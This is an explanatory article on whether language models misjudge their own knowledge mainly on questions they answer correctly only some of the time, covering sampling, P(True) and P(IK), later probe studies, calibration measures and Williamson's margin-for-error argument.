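# Do language models misjudge their own knowledge mainly on questions they answer correctly only some of the time?

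## What does it mean that a model knows an answer only some of the time?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. People use language models to answer questions, but some of the answers are wrong, so researchers also ask models, or train them, to estimate whether an answer is correct. This estimate, called a self-evaluation, helps a user only if it rises and falls with the model's accuracy, and often it doesn't. One hypothesis is that these failures occur mainly on questions the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

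If someone asks a model "Who was the third president of the United States?" 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation, it might give the right answer, Thomas Jefferson, 17 times, James Monroe 7 times, John Adams 4 times and George Washington twice. These counts are invented, but a prompt printed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) shows similar variation. It lists five attempts at the same question, and only two are Jefferson.

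The variation comes from sampling. At each step the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) gives a formula that amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling so that the total is 1. If "Jefferson" has probability 0.6 and "Monroe" 0.4 at temperature 1, then "Jefferson" comes up 69% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 55% of the time at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the more likely token, so the answer is always "Jefferson", though it would always be "Monroe" if the two probabilities were swapped.

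The success rate, p, is the probability that the model answers a given question correctly on one sampled attempt. It is usually estimated as the fraction of repeated attempts that are correct, here 17/30, or 0.57. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers per question at temperature 1. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, drew 50 from small models but only 5 from a larger one, because of the cost. The estimate is rough at these sample sizes. Seventeen correct out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.39 to 0.73, and a model with a true success rate of 0.8 on a question will get all 5 of 5 attempts right about a third of the time. A question is intermediate if its success rate is well away from both 0 and 1; 0.2 to 0.8 is a reasonable working range.

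The practical effect of temperature is less clear than the formula suggests. Fastowski and colleagues collected 1,000 questions per dataset that a model answered correctly at temperature 0, then asked each one 10 times at a series of temperatures up to 2. Accuracy fell for all five models, and the smaller ones lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases. But accuracy could only fall, because the test included only questions the model had answered correctly at temperature 0. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports a comparison without that selection, in which moving between temperatures 0 and 1 changed the rate of complete recall across 1,094 questions by less than half a percentage point for each of four recent models. This doesn't show that intermediate questions are rare, because the average can stay the same when temperature drops to 0 if the chance of a correct answer rises from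 0.6 to 1 on one question and falls from 0.4 to 0 on another.

### Difficult for whom?

People may call a question difficult because a model rarely answers it correctly, because most other models or people fail it, or because a human judge has rated it hard. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured difficulty as the share of eight models that got a problem wrong. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual set of questions about local cultures, instead uses human labels, with "easy" for widely shared common sense and "hard" for obscure institutional, historical or folkloric knowledge. Eight models averaged 54.7 on the easy and medium questions together and 38.9 on the hard ones, so the labels partly predict performance, but models still answer many hard questions correctly and miss many of the others.

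These senses agree only moderately. Bao and colleagues compared the share of models that failed each problem with difficulty labels derived from humans, and found rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 on two sets of competition mathematics problems (1 would mean the same ordering). The difficulty ranking also depends on the choice of models. When the researchers split their eight models into two groups of four, the groups' rankings correlated at 0.85 on one set and only 0.52 on the other.

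The distinction matters for self-evaluation because a model's estimate of its own chances might really be an estimate of how hard the question is in general. Kadavath and colleagues raise this worry about their own method, and Lugoloobi and colleagues provide some evidence for it. The latter trained probes, simple linear formulas applied to a model's internal activations from before it starts to answer, to predict both how hard each problem was for the students who had sat the contest and how often the model solved it. The probes predicted student difficulty (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64).

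Many questions that are hard for one model are easier for another. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design but with different training text, and found 650 trivia questions that only the first got right and 826 that only the second did. From here on, a hard question is one with a low success rate for the model being tested, regardless of how hard other models or people find it.

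### Where a success rate near one half comes from

In the Jefferson example, the prompt is fixed and the model could give any of several names, so all the variation comes from sampling. Changes in wording can also produce a success rate near one half. The model may answer one phrasing correctly nearly every time and another incorrectly nearly every time, so its average across phrasings is about half.

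Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, separated the effects of wording and resampling. They gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and drew five samples per wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Wording mattered more than resampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

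These figures limit how many questions can be intermediate, meaning that the model's success rate p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Two attempts at a question disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least 0.32 in that range. Since the average disagreement under a fixed wording is 6.6%, at most about a fifth of the questions can be intermediate. With varied wording, the limit is about half. The share of intermediate questions therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter varies the wording.

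Rewording a question can change whether a model answers it correctly. One problem from Bao and colleagues asks for the value of (x+2)², given √(x+2) = 2. Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option under the original wording and the right one under all seven rewordings. Only one of the eight reference models had failed the problem. Part of this sensitivity may have little to do with knowledge because, as *Know2Guess* (2026) points out, the answer to a single prompt depends on both what a model has stored and how well it follows instructions.

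A model can be right some of the time by guessing, without knowing the answer. If it picks at random between two options, it is right half the time. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with a less obvious example, in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. About three in four of those integers are composite, so a model that names one at random will appear to know the answer about 75% of the time.

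Educated guesses are harder to spot because a model can make the same one every time, so a high success rate doesn't prove knowledge either. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model may complete it with "Sweden" because it has stored the fact or because the name looks Swedish. They examined 1,209 statements that an older model, GPT-2 XL, completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They judged that the model probably relied on such shortcuts for 510 of the statements, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

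Finally, a model can be right only some of the time because the outcome itself is uncertain. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, built a test called LifeEval, which gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. The true probabilities come from official US life tables. Even a model that knew the tables perfectly would guess correctly only 56.8% of the time on average, and the probabilities it should report would average the same.

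If the success rate is 0.5, a model that reports a 0.5 chance of answering correctly is right in all of these cases. A yes or no to "do you know the answer?" is much harder to mark, because a model choosing blindly between two names doesn't know which is right, while one that produces the fact under half of all phrasings of the question arguably does know it. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) treats a fact as present in the model if at least one phrasing gets the model to produce it.

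### Measuring a self-evaluation

The report, c, is the number between 0 and 1, or the yes or no, that a self-evaluation produces. Kadavath and colleagues studied two kinds. P(True) is the probability a model gives to the claim that a particular proposed answer is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the model's estimate, made before it proposes any answer, of the probability that it will answer a question correctly.

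The gap is the report minus the success rate, c − p. If the model reports 0.9 on the Jefferson question, the gap is 0.9 − 0.57 = +0.33, and the model is overconfident. If it reports 0.4, the gap is −0.17, and the model is underconfident.

A researcher needs a threshold, t, to mark a yes or no, or to sort questions into known and unknown. A question counts as known if the model's success rate on it is above t. Kadavath and colleagues mostly used 0.5, but sometimes used 0.25 for a set of math word problems, of which few passed 0.5. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) allows any threshold between 0.5 and 1 on the probability of the right answer. For the same model, the Jefferson question is known at a threshold of 0.5 and unknown at 0.6.

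A model is calibrated if its reported confidence matches how often it is correct over many answers. For example, of 200 answers given with a confidence of 0.7, 140 should be correct. A model can be calibrated over a group of questions and still be far off on individual ones. Suppose a model always gets ten questions right and always gets ten others wrong, and reports a confidence of 0.5 on all twenty. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is off by 0.5 on every question. Testing whether errors in confidence are concentrated at some level of difficulty therefore requires estimating how often the model answers each question correctly, which a calibration chart doesn't show.

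AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known question gets a higher report than a randomly chosen unknown one. If two known questions get 0.9 and 0.6 and two unknown ones get 0.7 and 0.2, the known question has the higher report in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Halving every report would leave AUROC unchanged but ruin calibration. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, make the same distinction using terms from psychology, where sensitivity is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and calibration is separate.

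The Brier score reflects both. It is the mean squared difference between the report and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A report of 0.9 scores 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. The average over the 30 Jefferson attempts is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant report of 0.5 would get.

### Three possible curves

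If a model misjudges its knowledge mainly on questions it answers correctly only some of the time, a graph of the error in its reports against its success rate will have a hump in the middle. For example, the model might report 0.05 on questions it never gets right, 0.95 on questions it always gets right, and either 0.1 or 0.9, unpredictably, on questions it gets right half the time. The absolute error is then 0.05 at the ends and 0.4 in the middle. The graph has to show absolute error because overconfident and underconfident reports cancel in a signed average, which would remove the hump.

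Alternatively, a model may be overconfident by about the same amount everywhere, for example c = p + 0.15. The gap c − p then stays at 0.15 until p reaches 0.85, after which it must shrink because reported confidence can't exceed 1.

Overconfidence may instead grow as questions get harder. With c = 0.6 + 0.4p, the gap is 0 on questions the model always gets right, 0.3 on those it gets right half the time, and 0.6 on those it never gets right. Sometimes the gap also falls below zero on easy questions. Psychologists call this combination of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and Michael and colleagues look for it in language models. A model can produce the effect just by reporting 0.6 on every question. Its gap is then +0.6 on questions it never gets right and −0.4 on questions it always gets right, but only +0.1 on questions it gets right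 half the time, where the hump would put the worst errors.

### Error rate and share of errors

A hump would still not settle whether self-evaluation fails *mainly* in the middle, because "mainly" is a claim about a share of all errors, and a share depends on how many questions sit at each level. In this invented example a model gives yes-or-no reports on two sets of 1,000 questions, with the same error rates in both:

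| Success rate | Wrong reports | Set A: questions | Set A: errors | Set B: questions | Set B: errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near 1 | 5% | 600 | 30 | 400 | 20 |
| Intermediate | 30% | 100 | 30 | 400 | 120 |
| Near 0 | 20% | 300 | 60 | 200 | 40 |

Intermediate questions have the highest error rate in both sets. They account for 25% of the errors in set A and 67% in set B.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) gives a real example of the same arithmetic, though for wrong answers rather than wrong self-evaluations. A small model scored 6,529 questions about contracts by expected difficulty, and the top two bins held 23% of the questions and 66% of the estimated errors. By those estimates, an error was about 6.5 times as likely on a question in those bins as on one outside them. If the bins had held only 5% of the questions, with the same error rates, they would have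 held about a quarter of the errors.

Real benchmarks differ at least as much as sets A and B. Faghih and colleagues counted the questions that a model answers correctly under some wordings and wrongly under others, which is a looser criterion than the 0.2 to 0.8 range. For the median model, these made up 55% of TruthfulQA but 6% of SimpleQA. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, most of which the models never got right. A model with the same hump on both benchmarks could therefore misjudge its knowledge mainly on intermediate questions in TruthfulQA and mainly on questions it almost never answers correctly in SimpleQA.

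## How do P(True) and P(IK) work, and what did they show?

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked whether language models can judge their own answers, using a method called P(True), and predict which questions they will get right, using one called P(IK). They tested four models, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Nearly all the experiments used base models, which had been trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants.

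The researchers started with multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that the largest model gave to the listed options matched how often those options were correct. Across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, the researchers found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration. This is some evidence against the idea that self-evaluation gets steadily worse on harder material, but it is weak because two tasks with the same average accuracy can contain very different mixes of questions.

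### Judging a proposed answer

To get P(True), the researchers sample an answer from the model at temperature 1. They put the question and the answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)".

P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that one proposed answer is correct, so comparing it with the model's success rate on a question requires averaging it over many sampled answers. Suppose the correct answer is Jefferson and a model gives it on 57% of attempts. A perfect judge would report 1 for Jefferson and 0 for any other answer. Those reports average 0.57, which is the success rate, but no single report is close to it.

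Kadavath and colleagues expected a model's own answers to be harder for it to judge than answers written by people. A model's own answers are plausible to it, so they may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers. They found that answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the judging model. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if smaller models made cruder mistakes.

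The results depended heavily on the prompt. The basic version, which the researchers call zero-shot, contained six fixed examples but none from the dataset under test. With this prompt, the model's reports were poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5, and on arithmetic nearly every answer got more than 0.5. Even so, the 52B model gave noticeably higher reports to right answers than to wrong ones. Adding twenty examples from the same dataset improved calibration a good deal but AUROC much less, so the errors with the basic prompt were largely errors of scale. Such errors don't produce a hump, because reports near 0.5 are furthest off on questions the model always or never gets right.

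A third version shows the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. The samples show roughly how its answers are spread, for example that two of the five are "Jefferson". This improved self-evaluation significantly on short-answer tasks, and combining it with the twenty examples gave the lowest Brier scores. It helped less with computer code and with GSM8K, a set of math word problems. One possible reason is that agreement between samples is a poor sign of correctness when there are many ways to be right. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models often write a varied set of correct programs for the same problem. Agreement is also misleading when a model repeats a wrong answer.

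Answers that the 52B model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this gap widened with model size.

### Training a model to predict its success rate

P(IK) requires training, and the training data comes from the model's own attempts. For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the researchers sampled 30 answers at temperature 1. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 copies labelled "I don't know" into the training set. They then added a value head to the model, a small extra output that turns its internal state into a single number, and trained the head and the whole model together. The training used only the head's output at the last token of the question, and P(IK) is the value at that same position. (They also tried having the model state its confidence as a percentage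 in words, but early experiments showed no major gain.)

The conflicting labels might look like a flaw, since the same question appears as both known and unknown. They are what makes the method aim at the success rate. The training minimises cross-entropy, a loss that charges −ln c for a report of c on a copy labelled "I know" and −ln(1 − c) on a copy labelled "I don't know". If k of n answers are correct, the average loss on the question is

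L(c) = −(k/n) ln c − (1 − k/n) ln(1 − c).

The loss is lowest when c = k/n. For a question with 20 correct answers out of 30, the loss is 0.64 for a report of 0.67, 0.69 for 0.5, and 1.54 for 0.99. If the researchers had instead given the question a single label, "I know", because most of its answers were right, the loss would have kept falling as c approached 1, and training would have pushed the model to report a value near 1.

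This loss penalizes an error of the same size less when the true success rate is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1. Reporting 0.4 when the rate is 0.5 adds 0.020 to the loss, while reporting 0.85 when it is 0.95 adds 0.051. A network that can't fit every question can therefore lower its loss more by fitting the ones near 0 and 1, which would tend to produce a hump, with larger errors at middle success rates.

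There is also an opposite effect, because a network can only give different estimates for questions it can tell apart. If it can't tell questions the model always gets right from an equal number it always gets wrong, the estimate that minimises the loss is 0.5 for all of them. That estimate is also 0.5 for questions the model gets right half the time, where it is exactly correct. In general, a calibrated estimator that separates questions imperfectly tends to give estimates that are too high for questions with low success rates and too low for questions with high ones. The training target therefore doesn't determine where the errors will be.

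P(IK) is best read as a forecast of whether a model will answer correctly, whatever the reason, so it doesn't settle what it means for the model to "know" the answer. In an example from Owain Evans, a model is asked for a composite integer from 1 to 100. There are 74 such integers, so if the model picks at random from that range, about 22 of 30 copies of the question in the training data would be labelled "I know" and 8 "I don't know". A P(IK) of 0.74 would then match the model's success rate exactly, and any threshold up to 0.7 would count the question as known, even though the model might have no idea what a composite number is. Another model could have the same success rate on a question about a birth year because it partly remembers the fact, and its training data would have the same mix of labels.

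### How well the forecasts worked

On TriviaQA questions held out from training, the 52B model's P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The researchers then tried it on other kinds of task, including LAMBADA, where the model supplies a missing word in a passage. They trained a second version on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

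| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |

The trivia-trained version ranked arithmetic questions surprisingly well, but its reports were on the wrong scale, so its Brier score was worse on arithmetic than on trivia despite a higher AUROC. On LAMBADA its reports were low for every question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant report of 0.5 would get. This version was mostly underconfident outside trivia. Training on four tasks made the model overconfident on GSM8K, where it had been mostly underconfident. These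 look like shifts that affect a whole task at once, in a direction that depends on the training data, rather than a problem with intermediate questions in particular. Kadavath and colleagues point out that the GSM8K Brier scores also make the method look better than it is, because the model failed most of those problems and gave them low reports.

P(IK) did respond to changes in what the model could answer. The 52B model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%, although the P(IK) training had included no such articles. Hints for GSM8K problems also raised P(IK). Longer hints generally raised it more, and correct hints raised it more than incorrect ones, though incorrect hints also raised it somewhat.

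The test with two 12B models trained on different text gave a weaker result. On trivia questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 0.463, compared with 0.408 on questions that only the second got right. The second model averaged 0.477 on questions that only it got right and 0.409 on those that only the first got right. So each model's P(IK) reflected some of its own knowledge, beyond how hard the question is in general, but the difference in averages was only about 0.06.

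These questions probably include more intermediate ones than TriviaQA as a whole, since two similar models are most likely to disagree where neither is reliable. The small difference therefore suggests that P(IK) is bad at distinguishing the intermediate questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. But if the success rates were near one half, P(IK) scores of 0.41 to 0.48 were close to correct. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's record of successes. For the second model's record, starting from that model gave an AUROC of 0.872, against 0.846 when starting from the first. For the first model's record, the choice of starting model made no difference.

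### Where the errors were

The Brier scores for P(True) compare each report with the correctness of the single answer it was about. For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues explain in an appendix that they converted each success rate to 1 if it was above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, then scored the report against that value. This scoring target differs from the training target, so an estimator that learned its training target exactly would still score above zero. For example, on a question with a success rate of 0.6, an accurate report of 0.6 adds 0.16 to the Brier score, while an overconfident report of 1 adds nothing.

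The histograms of P(IK) have the same limitation. They divide questions into two groups at a threshold success rate, usually 0.5, and show that questions above it tend to get higher reports than those below, both on trivia and, less clearly, on other tasks. But a question with a success rate of 0.55 is usually in the same group as one the model always gets right. The calibration charts group questions by report instead of by success rate.

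Kadavath and colleagues don't state the size of the error at each success rate anywhere in the text, tables or captions, although 30 samples per question would have been enough for a rough estimate. An AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151 could come from errors mainly at middling success rates or mainly at very low and very high ones. The paper is sometimes good evidence that models have partial knowledge of their own abilities, but it doesn't show at which success rates that knowledge fails.

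### Later estimators that use only the question

These results come from 2022 models, and most models in use today have had further training as assistants. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models with such training and found them badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, though raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. Researchers have since mostly stopped retraining the whole model, which made P(IK) compute-intensive, and instead read the forecast from the internal state of an unchanged model.

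In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's activations over questions it got right, did the same for questions it got wrong, and scored new questions by their position along the line between the two averages. Across six open models, these scores predicted whether the model would answer correctly with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. The line found on trivia also worked on questions about which country a city is in (0.73 to 0.88) and when a notable person was born (0.68 to 0.83). On GSM8K it was close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.60.

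The researchers compared this with a classifier that used only a general-purpose numerical summary of the question's text, not the model's internal state. On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier did better for five of the six models. On cities and birth years, using the internal state worked better for all six. Much of what looks like self-knowledge on a familiar kind of question may therefore be knowledge of which questions are hard. How well the question's text alone predicts correctness varies between datasets. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on that text had an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on medical exam questions. On programming tasks, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a linear probe on the internal state and 0.66 for prompt length.

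Some estimators need no training. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether it can answer a question accurately, allowing only yes or no. They compute the probability of "yes" at many layers and tokens and take a weighted average. For the largest of their three models, with 14 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.72 on TriviaQA and 0.67 on GSM8K. In some cases, the weighting improved the ranking but worsened calibration. On TriviaQA, a plain average had a lower AUROC, 0.67, but its estimates were off by an average of 3.5 percentage points when grouped by confidence, compared with 26.5 for the weighted average.

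Waiting until the model has answered helps a little. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, trained small networks to predict from a model's internal state, before or after it answers, whether its answer is correct. For Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the predictions were right 73.8% of the time before the answer and up to 75.4% after it. Always predicting "no" would have been right 72.5% of the time, because the model answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. Most of the errors were overly cautious. Based on the published percentages, the networks predicted "no" for about two thirds of the questions the model answered correctly and "yes" for about 11% of those it got wrong. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the gain over a constant guess was larger, with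 72.0% right against 62.5% for always predicting "yes".

These results can't show whether the errors are on questions the model gets right only some of the time, because each study marks a question as known or unknown from a single answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Ni and colleagues all take the model's most likely token at each step, which hides any variation between attempts. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who list this as a limitation, also noticed that wrong birth years with high scores were often off by only a few years. The model might get some of those questions right on another attempt.

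### Forecasts scored against the success rate

Two studies from 2026 do estimate success rates. In one, by Lugoloobi and colleagues, probes predicted how difficult problems were for students better than they predicted the model's own success rate. The study also varied how much one model, GPT-OSS-20B, reasoned before answering. As the reasoning setting went from low to high, the rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40. With a more flexible probe, it fell to 0.11. Some of this decline may come from measuring success with only five attempts per problem, because a model that solves most problems will score five out of five on many of them, leaving little to rank. It is also plausible that the success of a long chain of reasoning is hard to predict before the reasoning starts.

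Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, come closest to the measurement that Kadavath and colleagues left out. They tested three models on seven datasets, sampled 100 answers per question, and scored forecasts by their squared distance from the success rate, with no threshold. One of their methods asks the model whether it can answer the question, yes or no. They call this P(True), but the prompt contains no proposed answer, so it is an untrained version of P(IK).

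Their main results are averages over whole datasets, but the baseline error can be used to calculate the maximum share of intermediate questions in each dataset. Yang and colleagues' baseline is a report drawn at random between 0 and 1, which has an expected squared error of 1/3 − p(1 − p). Subtracting the baseline error from 1/3 therefore gives the dataset's average p(1 − p). Every intermediate question has a p(1 − p) of at least 0.16, so dividing the average by 0.16 gives the maximum share. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, the baseline error is 0.3109, so the average p(1 − p) is 0.0224 and at most 14% of the questions can be intermediate. The table below lists the squared errors that Yang and colleagues report for six of the datasets, with this maximum share in the last column.

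| Qwen3-8B on | Yes-or-no question | Same, recalibrated | Trained probe | Intermediate questions, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.038 | 12% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.601 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 14% |
| MMLU (general exams) | 0.155 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 29% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.325 | 0.148 | 0.116 | 29% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.473 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 33% |
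| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.342 | 0.124 | 0.157 | 76% |

The yes-or-no method fails worst on SimpleQA, where overconfidence on hard questions is clearly a larger problem than errors on intermediate ones. A report can be off by at most 0.8 on an intermediate question, for a squared error of 0.64. If 14% of the questions had that error, they would contribute 0.09 of the total of 0.601. At least 85% of the squared error must therefore come from questions outside the intermediate range, and on a dataset this hard, those are mostly questions the model almost never gets right. The problem isn't universal, since the same method had an error of only 0.042 on SimpleQA with another model, Olmo-3-7B.

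Most of that error is also easy to remove. Yang and colleagues recalibrated the reports by fitting a rising curve from reports to success rates on separate questions from the same dataset, which cut the error on SimpleQA from 0.601 to 0.028. Qwen3-8B's reports were far too high for the dataset as a whole. Because the model could answer almost none of the questions, lowering all its reports was enough to make the error small.

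TriviaQA is a better test of the remaining errors, because they are still large there after recalibration and with a trained probe. If the probe's mean squared error of 0.116 came entirely from intermediate questions, which are at most 29% of the total, its reports on them would have to be off by about 0.63 (root mean square). On a question with a success rate of 0.5, even the worst possible report is off by only 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.55 for Olmo-3-7B and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, which can have more intermediate questions, up to 37% and 43%. It is implausible that a linear probe would make errors that large on intermediate questions and none on the rest. Intermediate questions may still have a higher error rate than others, but some of the probe's mistakes on trivia are almost certainly about questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

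## Why might self-evaluation fail near a threshold?

When a model says yes or no to whether its success rate on a question is above a threshold, two arguments give some reason to expect more errors on intermediate questions. The philosopher Timothy Williamson's argument is about what anyone can know near a boundary. The other argument is statistical and is about how often a noisy estimate falls on the wrong side of a cutoff.

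### A series of barely different cases

Williamson's argument, from his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), is about a person who wakes up freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she pays close attention to whether she feels cold, but the change from one millisecond to the next is too small for her to notice. Many people would say that whenever she feels cold, she can know it. Williamson's word for a condition like this is "luminous". Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument as four claims that can't all be true:

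- If she feels cold at one moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
- If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
- She feels cold at dawn.
- She doesn't feel cold at noon.

In Williamson's example, a woman feels cold at dawn but not at noon. Assume that whenever she feels cold she knows it, and that whenever she knows it she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating these two steps from dawn leads to the false conclusion that she feels cold at noon, so one of the assumptions must be false. Williamson keeps the second, which philosophers call the margin-for-error premise, and concludes that at some moment she feels cold and can't know it.

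The same argument applies to the condition "my success rate on this question is above t". Suppose t is 0.5, and a thousand changes to a model's parameters lower its success rate on the Jefferson question from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.001. After each change, someone asks the model whether its success rate is above 0.5, and a "yes" counts as believing that it is. If knowing this requires the rate to still be above 0.5 after the next change, a model with a rate of 0.501 can't know it, even though it's true. The margin may be much wider than one step. If knowing requires the rate to still be above 0.5 when it is 0.1 lower, the model can't know that its rate is above 0.5 until the rate is above 0.6. A similar argument gives a margin below the threshold, where the model can't know that its rate isn't above 0.5.

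### Does the premise hold?

Williamson defends the premise by appealing to safety, the idea that a belief counts as knowledge only if it couldn't easily have been false. Berker objects in *Luminosity Regained* that safety isn't enough, because it only rules out false beliefs in similar cases. Someone who stops believing that she feels cold at exactly the moment she stops feeling cold never has a false belief. Assuming that anyone who believes she feels cold at one moment still believes it a millisecond later would complete the defense, but it would also imply that she still believes she feels cold at noon.

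Berker thinks belief and feeling might match in this way because they may be constitutively tied. On this view, it is part of the nature of feeling cold that someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold will believe that she feels cold only if she really does. Many people who think feelings are luminous think so because they accept a tie like this, so an argument that assumes there is no such tie begs the question against them.

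Srinivasan replies that people have coarse dispositions to believe. Someone who believes that a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same about a jar of 999. So even if the person in the story happens to stop believing that she is cold at the right moment, she could easily have kept believing it while feeling exactly the same. That possible false belief makes her true belief a millisecond earlier unsafe.

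If feelings and beliefs about them were constitutively tied, the false belief would be impossible, so Srinivasan also gives a version of the argument that uses degrees of confidence. In one of her examples, Mirra looks at two rows of what seem to be barns, and believes something only if she is at least 70% confident of it. She is 70% confident that the first row is barns, and she is right. She is also 69% confident that the second row is barns, though it isn't. She has no false belief, but it seems odd to say that she knows the first row is barns. If knowing something requires that a person not be almost as confident of it in a similar case where it is false, then even a perfect match between beliefs and feelings doesn't make feelings luminous (always knowable to the person who has them).

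Berker finds this requirement too strict. If a person's confidence that she feels cold falls as the feeling fades, and her belief stops exactly when the feeling does, she seems as reliable as anyone could be. Srinivasan disagrees, using the example of Henry, whose confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals how full it is. When the glass is a fifth full, he is still 20% confident, although anyone can see that it isn't half full. A good judge's confidence would stay near 0 until the glass was almost half full and then rise steeply.

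Like Henry's confidence, a P(IK) report that always equals the success rate is a perfect estimate of that rate but a poor measure of confidence that the rate is above 0.5. At a success rate of 0.2, the report would be 0.2, but that confidence should be close to 0.

### Can a report be tied to a success rate?

Even if a constitutive tie holds for feelings, it is implausible for a success rate, because the rate depends on which answer is correct as well as on what the model does. Suppose a model names the same person as a country's president on 90% of attempts, and then the country elects someone else. The model's success rate drops from 90% to 10% or less. Nothing inside the model has changed, so its report of its success rate can stay the same, which couldn't happen if the two were constitutively tied.

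Self-evaluation is more plausibly tied to how often the model gives its most common answer, since this depends only on the model and its settings. But even a fact about the model may not influence its self-evaluation. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) distinguishes the information a system contains, which someone could recover by examining its internal states, from the information that shapes its judgments about itself. He argues that it is a mistake to assume a current language model's self-assessment can draw on everything in the model that responds to its errors.

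### A judgment can be true without being knowledge

Williamson's argument is about knowledge, and it doesn't show that judgments near the threshold are often false. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, explains why a related argument of Williamson's can't simply be restated in terms of belief. In that argument, Mr. Magoo is looking at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He knows that it isn't 1 inch tall, and he knows that he can't rule out a height only an inch from the true one. Suppose that whenever he knows something, he knows that he knows it. He can then reason that the tree isn't 2 inches tall, because if it were, he wouldn't know that it isn't 1 inch tall, and he does know that.

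If he keeps reasoning this way, an inch at a time, he ends up knowing that the tree isn't 666 inches tall. That is a contradiction, because the tree is 666 inches tall and nobody can know something false. If we replace "knows" with "believes" throughout, he ends up only with a false belief, which is not a contradiction.

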